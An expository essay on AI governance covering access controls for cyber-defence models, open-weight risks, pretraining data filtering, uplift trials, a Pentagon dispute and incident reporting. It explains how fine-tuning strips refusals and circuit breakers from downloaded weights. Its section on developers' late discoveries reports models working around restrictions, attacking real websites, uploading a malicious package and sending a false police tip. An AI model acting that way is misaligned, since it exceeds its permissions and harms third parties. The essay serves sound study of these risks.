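Anthropic gives independent researchers no more than Defense Access, however skilled they are. Under Glasswing they had no access to Mythos at all. Many of them earn rewards by reporting flaws in large companies' software. Mosk found that, after the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to remain active. The restricted release therefore shifted their work toward software that Mythos had not examined. The figures do not measure their earnings.

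Companies in China and Russia could never join. Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to technology firms in those two countries. Different disclosure rules may explain some of the gap, and the excluded firms had other, weaker models. Still, people all over the world use Lenovo computers and Huawei equipment, so flaws that these companies fail to find can harm users worldwide.

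Anthropic considers an applicant's location because a government could force a company to hand over its access. An identity check cannot remove this serious risk, because the company may be exactly what it claims to be. *Asymmetry by Design* describes the opposing risk that attackers get similar abilities by stealing a model, building one or using an open one, while defenders who obeyed the rules go without.

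A better option for small organisations is to let someone else use the model for them. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that a trusted operator, perhaps a government, keep a powerful system to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. Anthropic already allows a version of this. An approved security firm can apply to use Claude on a client's systems, provided the client sees only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into services for their customers.

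A small hospital without security staff would probably gain more from such a service than from its own account, but it would still have to pay for the service. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help to reach more defenders. This should make cost less of a barrier, but it won't help people in countries where Daybreak is unavailable.

### Companies as judges of who is a defender

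OpenAI wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria, such as identity checks, in place of case-by-case judgments. Objective criteria reduce favouritism, but OpenAI still chooses and applies them. Its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals' access, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

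Anthropic publishes more about the evidence it wants and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. But it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. This is sensible, but it requires political judgment. A European electricity company that wants the highest tier needs approval from a US company that consults the US government.

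Wybitul proposes relying on credentials that other institutions already issue. Anthropic partly does this by accepting recognised certificates and accreditations for security testers, so it doesn't have to judge every applicant's competence itself. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries have no equivalent certificates and suggests manual approval for researchers there, which gives the decision back to the company. Outside credentials also don't protect people whose access the company later withdraws. Like banned users, these people would need an outside body to hear their appeals.

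## Uses that the developer cannot see

A developer cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded its model by closing their account. When Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the model's developer, Z.ai, could not read their requests, ask who they were or stop them. A government that runs a model on a classified network usually has a contract with the supplier, but the supplier may also be unable to see what the government does with the model.

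### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Some safeguards are programs or procedures that surround a model on the developer's servers. Others are part of the weights, so every copy has them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, usage limits and bans | Developer's servers | They do not apply |
| Filters and probes on requests and answers | Developer's servers | The user can leave them out |
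| Monitoring of many requests over time | Developer's servers | The developer receives no records |
| Trained refusals | Weights | They remain until someone trains them away |
| Removal of knowledge after training | Weights | It remains, but is often shallow |
| Omission of material from training | Weights | It remains, and is harder to reverse |

Corrections don't reach every copy. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the ability will keep the old version.

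The fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals also defeats other protections added after training, because those protections mostly leave the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to defeat them. Fine-tuning can also do this by accident. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, much as a company might train a model on its own documents.

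One person can remove a safeguard for everyone by publishing a copy of the system without it. Suppose 1,000 people are able to do this and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a tougher safeguard cuts each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one does so falls to about 10%. Tougher safeguards are therefore worth having, but the developer has to plan for the most determined of the thousand people rather than a typical one.

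### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns something is safer to publish than one that learns it and then has it suppressed. They trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the training data unfiltered for some versions and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

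They began with 24,453 documents on such subjects and used another model to extract the key terms. They flagged every training document containing two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents. A milder version added a step in the short final stage of training, where they ran a classifier on the flagged documents and restored those it labelled harmless. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

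The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public test of fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran another version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

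The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. Enough further training can still restore the missing ability, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect good training material to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Assembling the harmless dataset and its tests cost over $200,000.

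A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, because it depends on programming skill, which a developer cannot remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

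Later work has made filtering look more promising, but also less sufficient on its own. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model on filtered text and periodically adjust its weights to make it worse at the unwanted subject. When they tested this on medical knowledge, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

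Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it did not. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 and 0.231, respectively. Filtering out viral proteins therefore removed much of the improvement that larger models would have made on those proteins, with almost no effect on their improvement on other proteins.

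But further training restored the lost performance at modest cost. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that somebody may also have to control access to the models or the data. They measured how well the models predict, not whether anyone could use the predictions to do harm, so the restored performance does not show that the danger returned.

### Legitimate users of the missing knowledge

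Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations, including some linked to breast cancer. According to Brixi, Durrant and colleagues in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the developers filtered out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model's predictions about proteins from human viruses then did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the developers tried to get it to write such proteins, the results were essentially random.

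The developers intended this, but vaccine designers also want good predictions about human viruses. The excluded group is also much broader than the viruses that could be used to harm people. It includes viruses that damage crops and sicken livestock, so a plant scientist trying to protect cassava loses the model's help. The developers may have had good reason to exclude so many, since data about one virus can be informative about its relatives. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some viral families had little effect on their models' performance on others, which suggests that a narrower exclusion would spare more legitimate work. But it would also leave an attacker more to build on if the list of dangerous viruses turned out to be incomplete.

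Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and warned that further training might get around the data exclusion. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a later study improved some of the model's dual-use abilities that way. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the study restored.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can give a qualified virologist more than it gives the public. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest offering a filtered model to everyone and a complete one to trusted users. They find that the developer could add the missing knowledge back fairly efficiently, without training a second model from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights, much like Wybitul's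 separate module, so that the developer can remove it from the published copy. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can access. Each of these approaches would help the virologist, who would however have to apply to a company again.

A developer can also filter training data for worse reasons. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that filtering is dual-use, because the same methods can remove a historical event or a political view. Even crude keyword filters can remove a particular event, and classifiers can remove more abstract ideas. Someone who filters a public dataset may also shape the models of other developers who don't know it was filtered.

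Users would struggle to notice that a topic had been filtered out of a model's training data. A model trained on nothing about a massacre will not refuse to discuss it, and its ignorance will look like any other gap in its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. A developer could publish its filtering criteria without publishing the dangerous documents, and outsiders could then at least debate what should be removed.

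### Why publish weights at all

Much of what outsiders know about how language models work internally comes from studying models with open weights, as in the *AuditBench* experiments. Researchers can change these models, repeat one another's work and publish what they find without asking the developer. An auditor who examines a downloaded file also knows that it will not change, whereas a company can replace the model on its servers after the audit.

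Open weights also allow private use. A hospital can have a model summarise patients' records without sending them to another company, and a lawyer can do the same with a client's papers. The hackers who installed open models on networks they had taken over benefited from the same privacy.

The third benefit is that users do not depend on the provider. Hugging Face's defenders could continue after the commercial models refused, and a downloaded model would also have kept working through the June export controls. O'Brien and colleagues also list spreading power as a benefit, since otherwise a few companies decide who may use the most capable systems and for what.

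However, attackers gain the same independence, and the open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* refused almost none of their requests. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If the gap is still about that size, keeping a dangerous ability on a company's servers mainly delays its spread. The delay is useful in computer security, where defenders can use it to repair flaws, but less useful in biology, where there may be nothing to repair. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for a model good at programming than for one good at designing biological viruses, and filtering is most useful for the second kind.

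Before release, the developer ought to test the model with its refusals trained away and its filters removed, as an attacker would eventually have it. Tests of the unaltered version can make the model look safer than it will be a few weeks after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists realistic testing of this kind as an unsolved problem, along with how to track what happens to a model after its release.

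### The double black box

Governments can further train a model on data that few other users have. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of biological models, warns that state-controlled data can make it hard for outsiders to know what a model can do. For example, if an intelligence agency trained a model on intercepted messages, nobody outside the agency could test the result.

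Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has worked as a National Security Council lawyer, calls this situation a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand. The outer box is the secretive institution that runs it. Legislators, judges and the public have trouble finding out what the institution does, and the officials they question struggle to understand the system themselves.

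Suppose a model picks 50 names from a list of a million travellers, and an agency puts those people under surveillance. The agency's analysts may not know why the model chose them. If a bank used a model to screen loan applicants, some of those wrongly rejected would complain, and their complaints might expose a pattern. The 50 travellers do not know they were chosen, so they cannot offer evidence of a mistake. If a legislative committee asks the agency to justify a name, officials may have only the model's own explanation, and such explanations are often unreliable.

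Secrecy thus excludes many of the outsiders who might compensate for the model's opacity, including independent researchers, journalists and the people the model harms. The agency could reduce the problem by testing the model thoroughly itself, and some agencies have very capable staff, but the agency's critics would still have to trust the results it reports.

If researchers learned to explain every output, the analyst could say why the model chose each name. But the committee would still learn only what the agency chose to disclose or was legally required to disclose.

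### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Disagreements about military use rarely become public, but one did in 2026. According to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the US defence department, now known as the Department of War, started to use Claude in 2024 for work connected to military operations. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with different safeguards.

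Anthropic loosened its terms for these customers but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

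Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances about the two uses, while the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

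The bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance raise different problems. Someone might oppose autonomous weapons because nobody can yet predict well enough what a model will do in combat, and understanding the model better could answer that objection. It would not answer an objection to mass surveillance, because a more reliable model would make the surveillance more effective.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case went on. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain designation. According to MeriTalk, these decisions left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

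The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026) reports that in August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its "arrogance". Lin found no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the appeals court ruled two to one for the government in the narrower Washington case, which concerned the department's powers under a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

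Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It also held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

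Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, but as of 20 November it had not yet decided.

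The department's worry about refusals is partly reasonable, because a commander who can't inspect a model can't be sure when it will refuse, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. This is a reason to ask suppliers to disclose and test their restrictions in advance, but not to remove all restrictions. Allowing "any lawful use" only shifts the dispute to what is lawful, which the government may interpret in secret.

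### Checking a limit inside a closed network

Even if Anthropic had kept its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, it would have needed a way to know whether the department was obeying it. Training Claude to refuse such surveillance would help little. An analyst could give Claude a batch of messages and ask who knows whom, and the messages might not show whether their senders were American or whether a court had approved the search. A model that refused every such request would also refuse ordinary work on foreign spies.

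The supplier could ask for a count of the tokens the model processes, which would not reveal any secrets in the messages. Reading 100 messages a day from each of a million people, at 200 tokens per message, would take 20 billion tokens a day. The count might show use on that scale, but not whether the messages were foreign. It would not help enforce the ban on autonomous weapons, since a decision to fire might take only a few hundred tokens.

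Anthropic employees with security clearances could see more if the department let them read a sample of requests. They would be outside reviewers, like METR's team at Anthropic, and the department could end their access. They could object inside the department and advise Anthropic to end the contract, but they could not tell the public what they had read. Software could make the sample more trustworthy by keeping a record of each request that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, but the record wouldn't show what officers did with the answers.

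Unlike a supplier, a legislature can demand documents, question officials under oath and refuse to pay for a programme. Deeks has suggested American law on covert action as a model for the riskiest national security uses of AI. That law requires the president to approve a covert action in writing and to inform the congressional intelligence committees. A similar law for AI would at least make a named person responsible for each high-risk use.

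Such checks can fall short, as they did with secret surveillance in the United States. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court and the knowledge of the congressional intelligence committees. Most of the public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leak in 2013. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on had never authorised the programme. An "any lawful use" clause would have done little to restrain the programme in the meantime, because the officials running it considered it lawful.

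Inspectors general, who investigate departments from within, could sample the records of use rather than rely only on officials' assurances. If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds no violation, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate. That would still allow up to 10,000 violations in a million tasks, so the inspector would want a larger sample, or one concentrated on the offices most likely to break the rule. An inspector has an advantage over an outside auditor who tests the model with invented requests, because the inspector's sample comes from what people really did with it.

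However, the sample can cover only what the log records. An office that wanted to avoid the log could run an open-weight model on a separate computer, where a supplier's terms and usage tracking would not apply. An inspector would need purchase records, budgets and somebody in the office who was willing to talk to find that computer.

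## Measuring whether a system does more good or harm

Even an inspector who found every hidden computer would learn only how people used a model, not whether that use left anyone better or worse off. People who do harm with a model, such as thieves, usually hide both what they did and the software that helped. Benefits often go unrecorded too, because many are small and spread across many people, such as the hour a programmer saves. Other benefits come from preventing harm. If a hospital uses a model to repair a security flaw before a criminal finds it, there is no break-in to record.

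### Marginal risk

Suppose investigators find that attackers used a model in 12 hospital break-ins last year. Some of the attackers would have succeeded with older tools, so the model should not be blamed for all 12. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes looking at marginal risk, the additional risk society faces because of a technology. The comparison may be with older technology, closed models or some other reference point.

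Suppose there would have been 20 break-ins in a year without the model. Hospitals used the model to repair flaws, which prevented five. Attackers used it in 12 break-ins, but nine of those would have happened anyway, so it added three. That makes 18 break-ins (20 − 5 + 3), two fewer than without the model, so it did slightly more good than harm. But the investigators' only evidence about the model is that attackers used it 12 times. They can't observe how many break-ins there would have been without it, because it existed that year.

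Companies now use marginal risk to decide what to release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's open-weight model as "Limited" for biological, chemical and hacking risks and for loss of control, meaning that it does not materially expand these threats compared with similar open-weight models. By this standard, a model can outscore most experts and still add little risk. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test where a typical expert scores below 33%, but it ranked eighth among 13 open models.

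That reasoning is sound for a single release, but the baseline rises with each release. If each new model raises the chance of a disaster by 5% over the one before, no single release looks important, yet after 14 releases the chance has almost doubled. A developer can avoid this by also comparing the risk with its level in a fixed year, such as the last year before any open model had the ability.

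### Trials with novices

A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison by giving a model to one group of people and withholding it from another. Researchers call the difference in what the groups achieve "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

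The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

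So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI probably helped a little, but the trial does not establish that it did.

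The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text.

AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and computer-based design problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Compared with using the internet alone, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is the ratio of the odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Only 47 of the participants were randomly assigned to one condition, while the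 other ten alternated between working with and without AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, which tested an unreleased Amazon model. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

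Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The model had to improve at least one grade by a tenth of its scale or more for both new and revised plans, and both improvements had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat test found no material uplift. As with MegaSyn's molecules, nobody tested the plans in practice, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked.

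### What a harmless task can stand in for

Researchers cannot ethically ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so trials test them on tasks that need some of the same skills. The laboratory trial tested whether people could keep cells alive and assemble DNA correctly. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Someone who passed every task might therefore still fail to make a weapon.

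Failure on the easier task is stronger evidence, but it has limits too. The participants had eight weeks, worked four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. An attacker with a year and someone to help might do better. The models were also from 2025, and later ones make fewer mistakes.

Linking the stand-in task to real harm takes judgement, which Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to measure in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists overestimated most, with a median of 40%.

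The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the chance at 0.7%. So they thought a fivefold effect on the laboratory tasks would come with only about twice the danger, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

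These trials would still be needed even if researchers understood the models completely. They could then predict a model's answers to a novice, but whether the cells survive depends on the novice's manual skill.

### Attack and defence in computer security

Computer security has far more data on real events than biology does, and much of the data on defence comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what happened to the flaws from that scan, based on the dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted in May and a later check in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

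| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months into the project |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of repairs in May. Maintainers had little time, some repair flaws without announcing it, and many are overworked. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The model finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and until a flaw is repaired, an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

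The later figure for repairs is uncertain because Anthropic reports 421 on its dashboard but lists 202 in its itemised ledger. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company asks for trust instead of releasing details. Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is reasonable, but that does not explain why Anthropic's two repair totals differ.

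Counts of attacks come mostly from companies that sell security products. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck (2026) identified 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 in the same period, and 82 on the US government's list. The lists differ in scope and standard of evidence, so the sixfold gap between the highest and lowest counts doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong.

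The evidence on speed also seems to conflict. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time before attackers exploited a flaw was 63 days in 2018. Google Cloud (2026) puts it at minus seven days, which means that attackers were on average a week ahead. Yet VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited the flaw by the day of publication in only 23% of cases in early 2026, down from 29% in 2025. This may partly be because a few extreme cases can shift an average. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after publication and one flaw 97 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after publication. The two companies also studied different periods and different cases.

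It is also unclear whether attacks are becoming more common. Rapid7 (2026) reports that newly exploited flaws rose by as much as 40% in the second quarter. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) describes a fall from 1.9% to 1.4% in the share of published flaws that were exploited. Both can be right if the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited.

VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited 14 of 1,061 published flaws found with AI tools, and one of the 126 published from Glasswing. These figures cover what happened to flaws after someone disclosed them, so they don't count attacks in which someone used AI. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to publish it, and an intrusion often looks the same whether a person or a model issued the commands. Anthropic could trace the 2025 espionage campaign to AI because the attackers were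 using its service, but not all attackers do, so the known cases are a minimum.

Comparing thousands of discovered flaws with a handful of known AI attacks therefore doesn't show that defence is winning, because discovering a flaw only creates an opportunity to prevent harm. If attackers would have exploited 1.4% of the 202 repaired flaws, the repairs stopped them from exploiting about three. Counting flaws also doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, since each of those three might have exposed one company or ten thousand.

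A trial can measure a system's benefits and harms on the same scale. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 40 people with security testing experience into 20 matched pairs and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant. Everyone had eight hours to test the same network. Those with AI made more valid findings and reached more machines, although the highest score went to someone working without it. Those with AI also probed many more machines that they had no permission to test, even though the participants had no wish to do harm.

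### Effects that developers discover late

A developer may not know what its own models have done on its own computers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

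Anthropic found other incidents only by searching old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security exercises in which Anthropic told models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Anthropic says that the models were only trying to solve the exercises and never hid what they did. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked.

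Anthropic had the models, the transcripts and a strong incentive to avoid embarrassment. It still discovered the problem late, because someone has to suspect a problem before searching millions of records for it. Anthropic would find it much harder to learn the effects of a customer's use, since the damage may appear only on a third party's computer.

### What incident reports collect and miss

Incident reporting is one way to learn about harm to people other than a system's users. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can add to, relies heavily on news stories. Such collections are useful for showing that a kind of harm can happen and how it came about, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a harm is recorded only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and chooses to report it.

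Suppose a model contributes to 1,000 harms in a year. If victims notice 50% of them, connect 20% of those to AI, and report 30% of the harms they connect, an incident database receives 30 reports. If investigators then become twice as good at recognising AI's part, the reports double to 60 although the harm has not changed. Privacy and embarrassment also keep cases out of the database, and gradual harms, such as a profession losing its skills, may never produce an event to report.

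Mandatory reporting leaves companies less choice about what to disclose. California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip marked as spam would probably not qualify. The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that rarely searches its records can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

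These systems should also record near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a scheme run by NASA, and they usually get some protection from penalties in return. A similar scheme for AI would collect events like the Philadelphia tip, which did little damage but revealed a weakness. Even a perfect scheme would leave out the good a system does, because nobody files a report when a model helps.

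### Waiting for evidence or acting without it

Some people argue for waiting because the evidence of harm is weak. The experts who predicted large effects in the laboratory trial were wrong, and restrictions based on their forecasts would have burdened biologists for little benefit. Safeguards already cause problems, as when filters blocked Hugging Face's staff during an attack. Better evidence might also show that the danger is in a different area, as it did when Amazon's model gave material help with radiological plans but not biological ones.

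One reason to act early is that such evidence arrives slowly. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's senior authors says that the trial took four people over a year, and that companies released four leading models while it was running. The post recommends large trials about twice a year. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because good filters take months to develop. It accepts that companies might tolerate some extra risk between trials, but only where they can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards.

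Some dangers are also too rare to measure before they happen. The forecasters put the annual risk for the imaginary trial at 0.7% instead of 0.3%, which amounts to one extra outbreak every 250 years on average. No one could detect that change by counting outbreaks, but if an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, preventing the increase would be worth $4 billion a year.

That calculation is weak because its probabilities are guesses. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The expected damage is $50 million a year at the lower figure and $10 billion at the higher one, so the calculation can justify almost nothing or a great deal depending on which forecast is used.

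Whether to restrict a model before there is evidence of harm depends on how hard each possible mistake would be to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters later if the model proves harmful, or relax them if they block too much. Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting until after release to see whether they cause harm gives up the chance to prevent it. For open-weight models with serious biological abilities, it makes sense to require evidence of safety before release, even though no trial has yet shown that such models help a novice make a weapon.

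## How laws and treaties define what they regulate

A law that requires evidence of safety before release has to define which models need it. Lawmakers can define those models by their purpose, the computing used to train them or what they can do. They can also regulate something other than the model, such as a company's procedures, a person's harmful act or a transfer to another country. The table shows what a regulator has to observe in each case and the situation in early December 2026.

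| What the rule covers | What the regulator has to observe | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The maker's documents and advertising | A general-purpose model has no single purpose | EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 |
| Training compute | Number of chips and hours of use | Only loosely related to ability | EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, in force |
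| Ability | Test results | Tests can miss abilities | US order of 2023, no longer in force |
| Company procedures | Plans, records and audits | A company can follow a procedure that doesn't work | California's S.B. 53, in force |
| Conduct and harm | Who did what, and what it caused | Intent and cause are hard to prove | Computer crime laws, in force |
| Transfer | What crosses a border and who receives it | Files cross borders unseen | Export control lists, in force |

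### Intended purpose

The EU's AI Act reserves some of its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Most high-risk categories are uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, according to the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A regulator can therefore establish the purpose from those materials, without examining the model. This works well for a tool sold only to screen job applicants.

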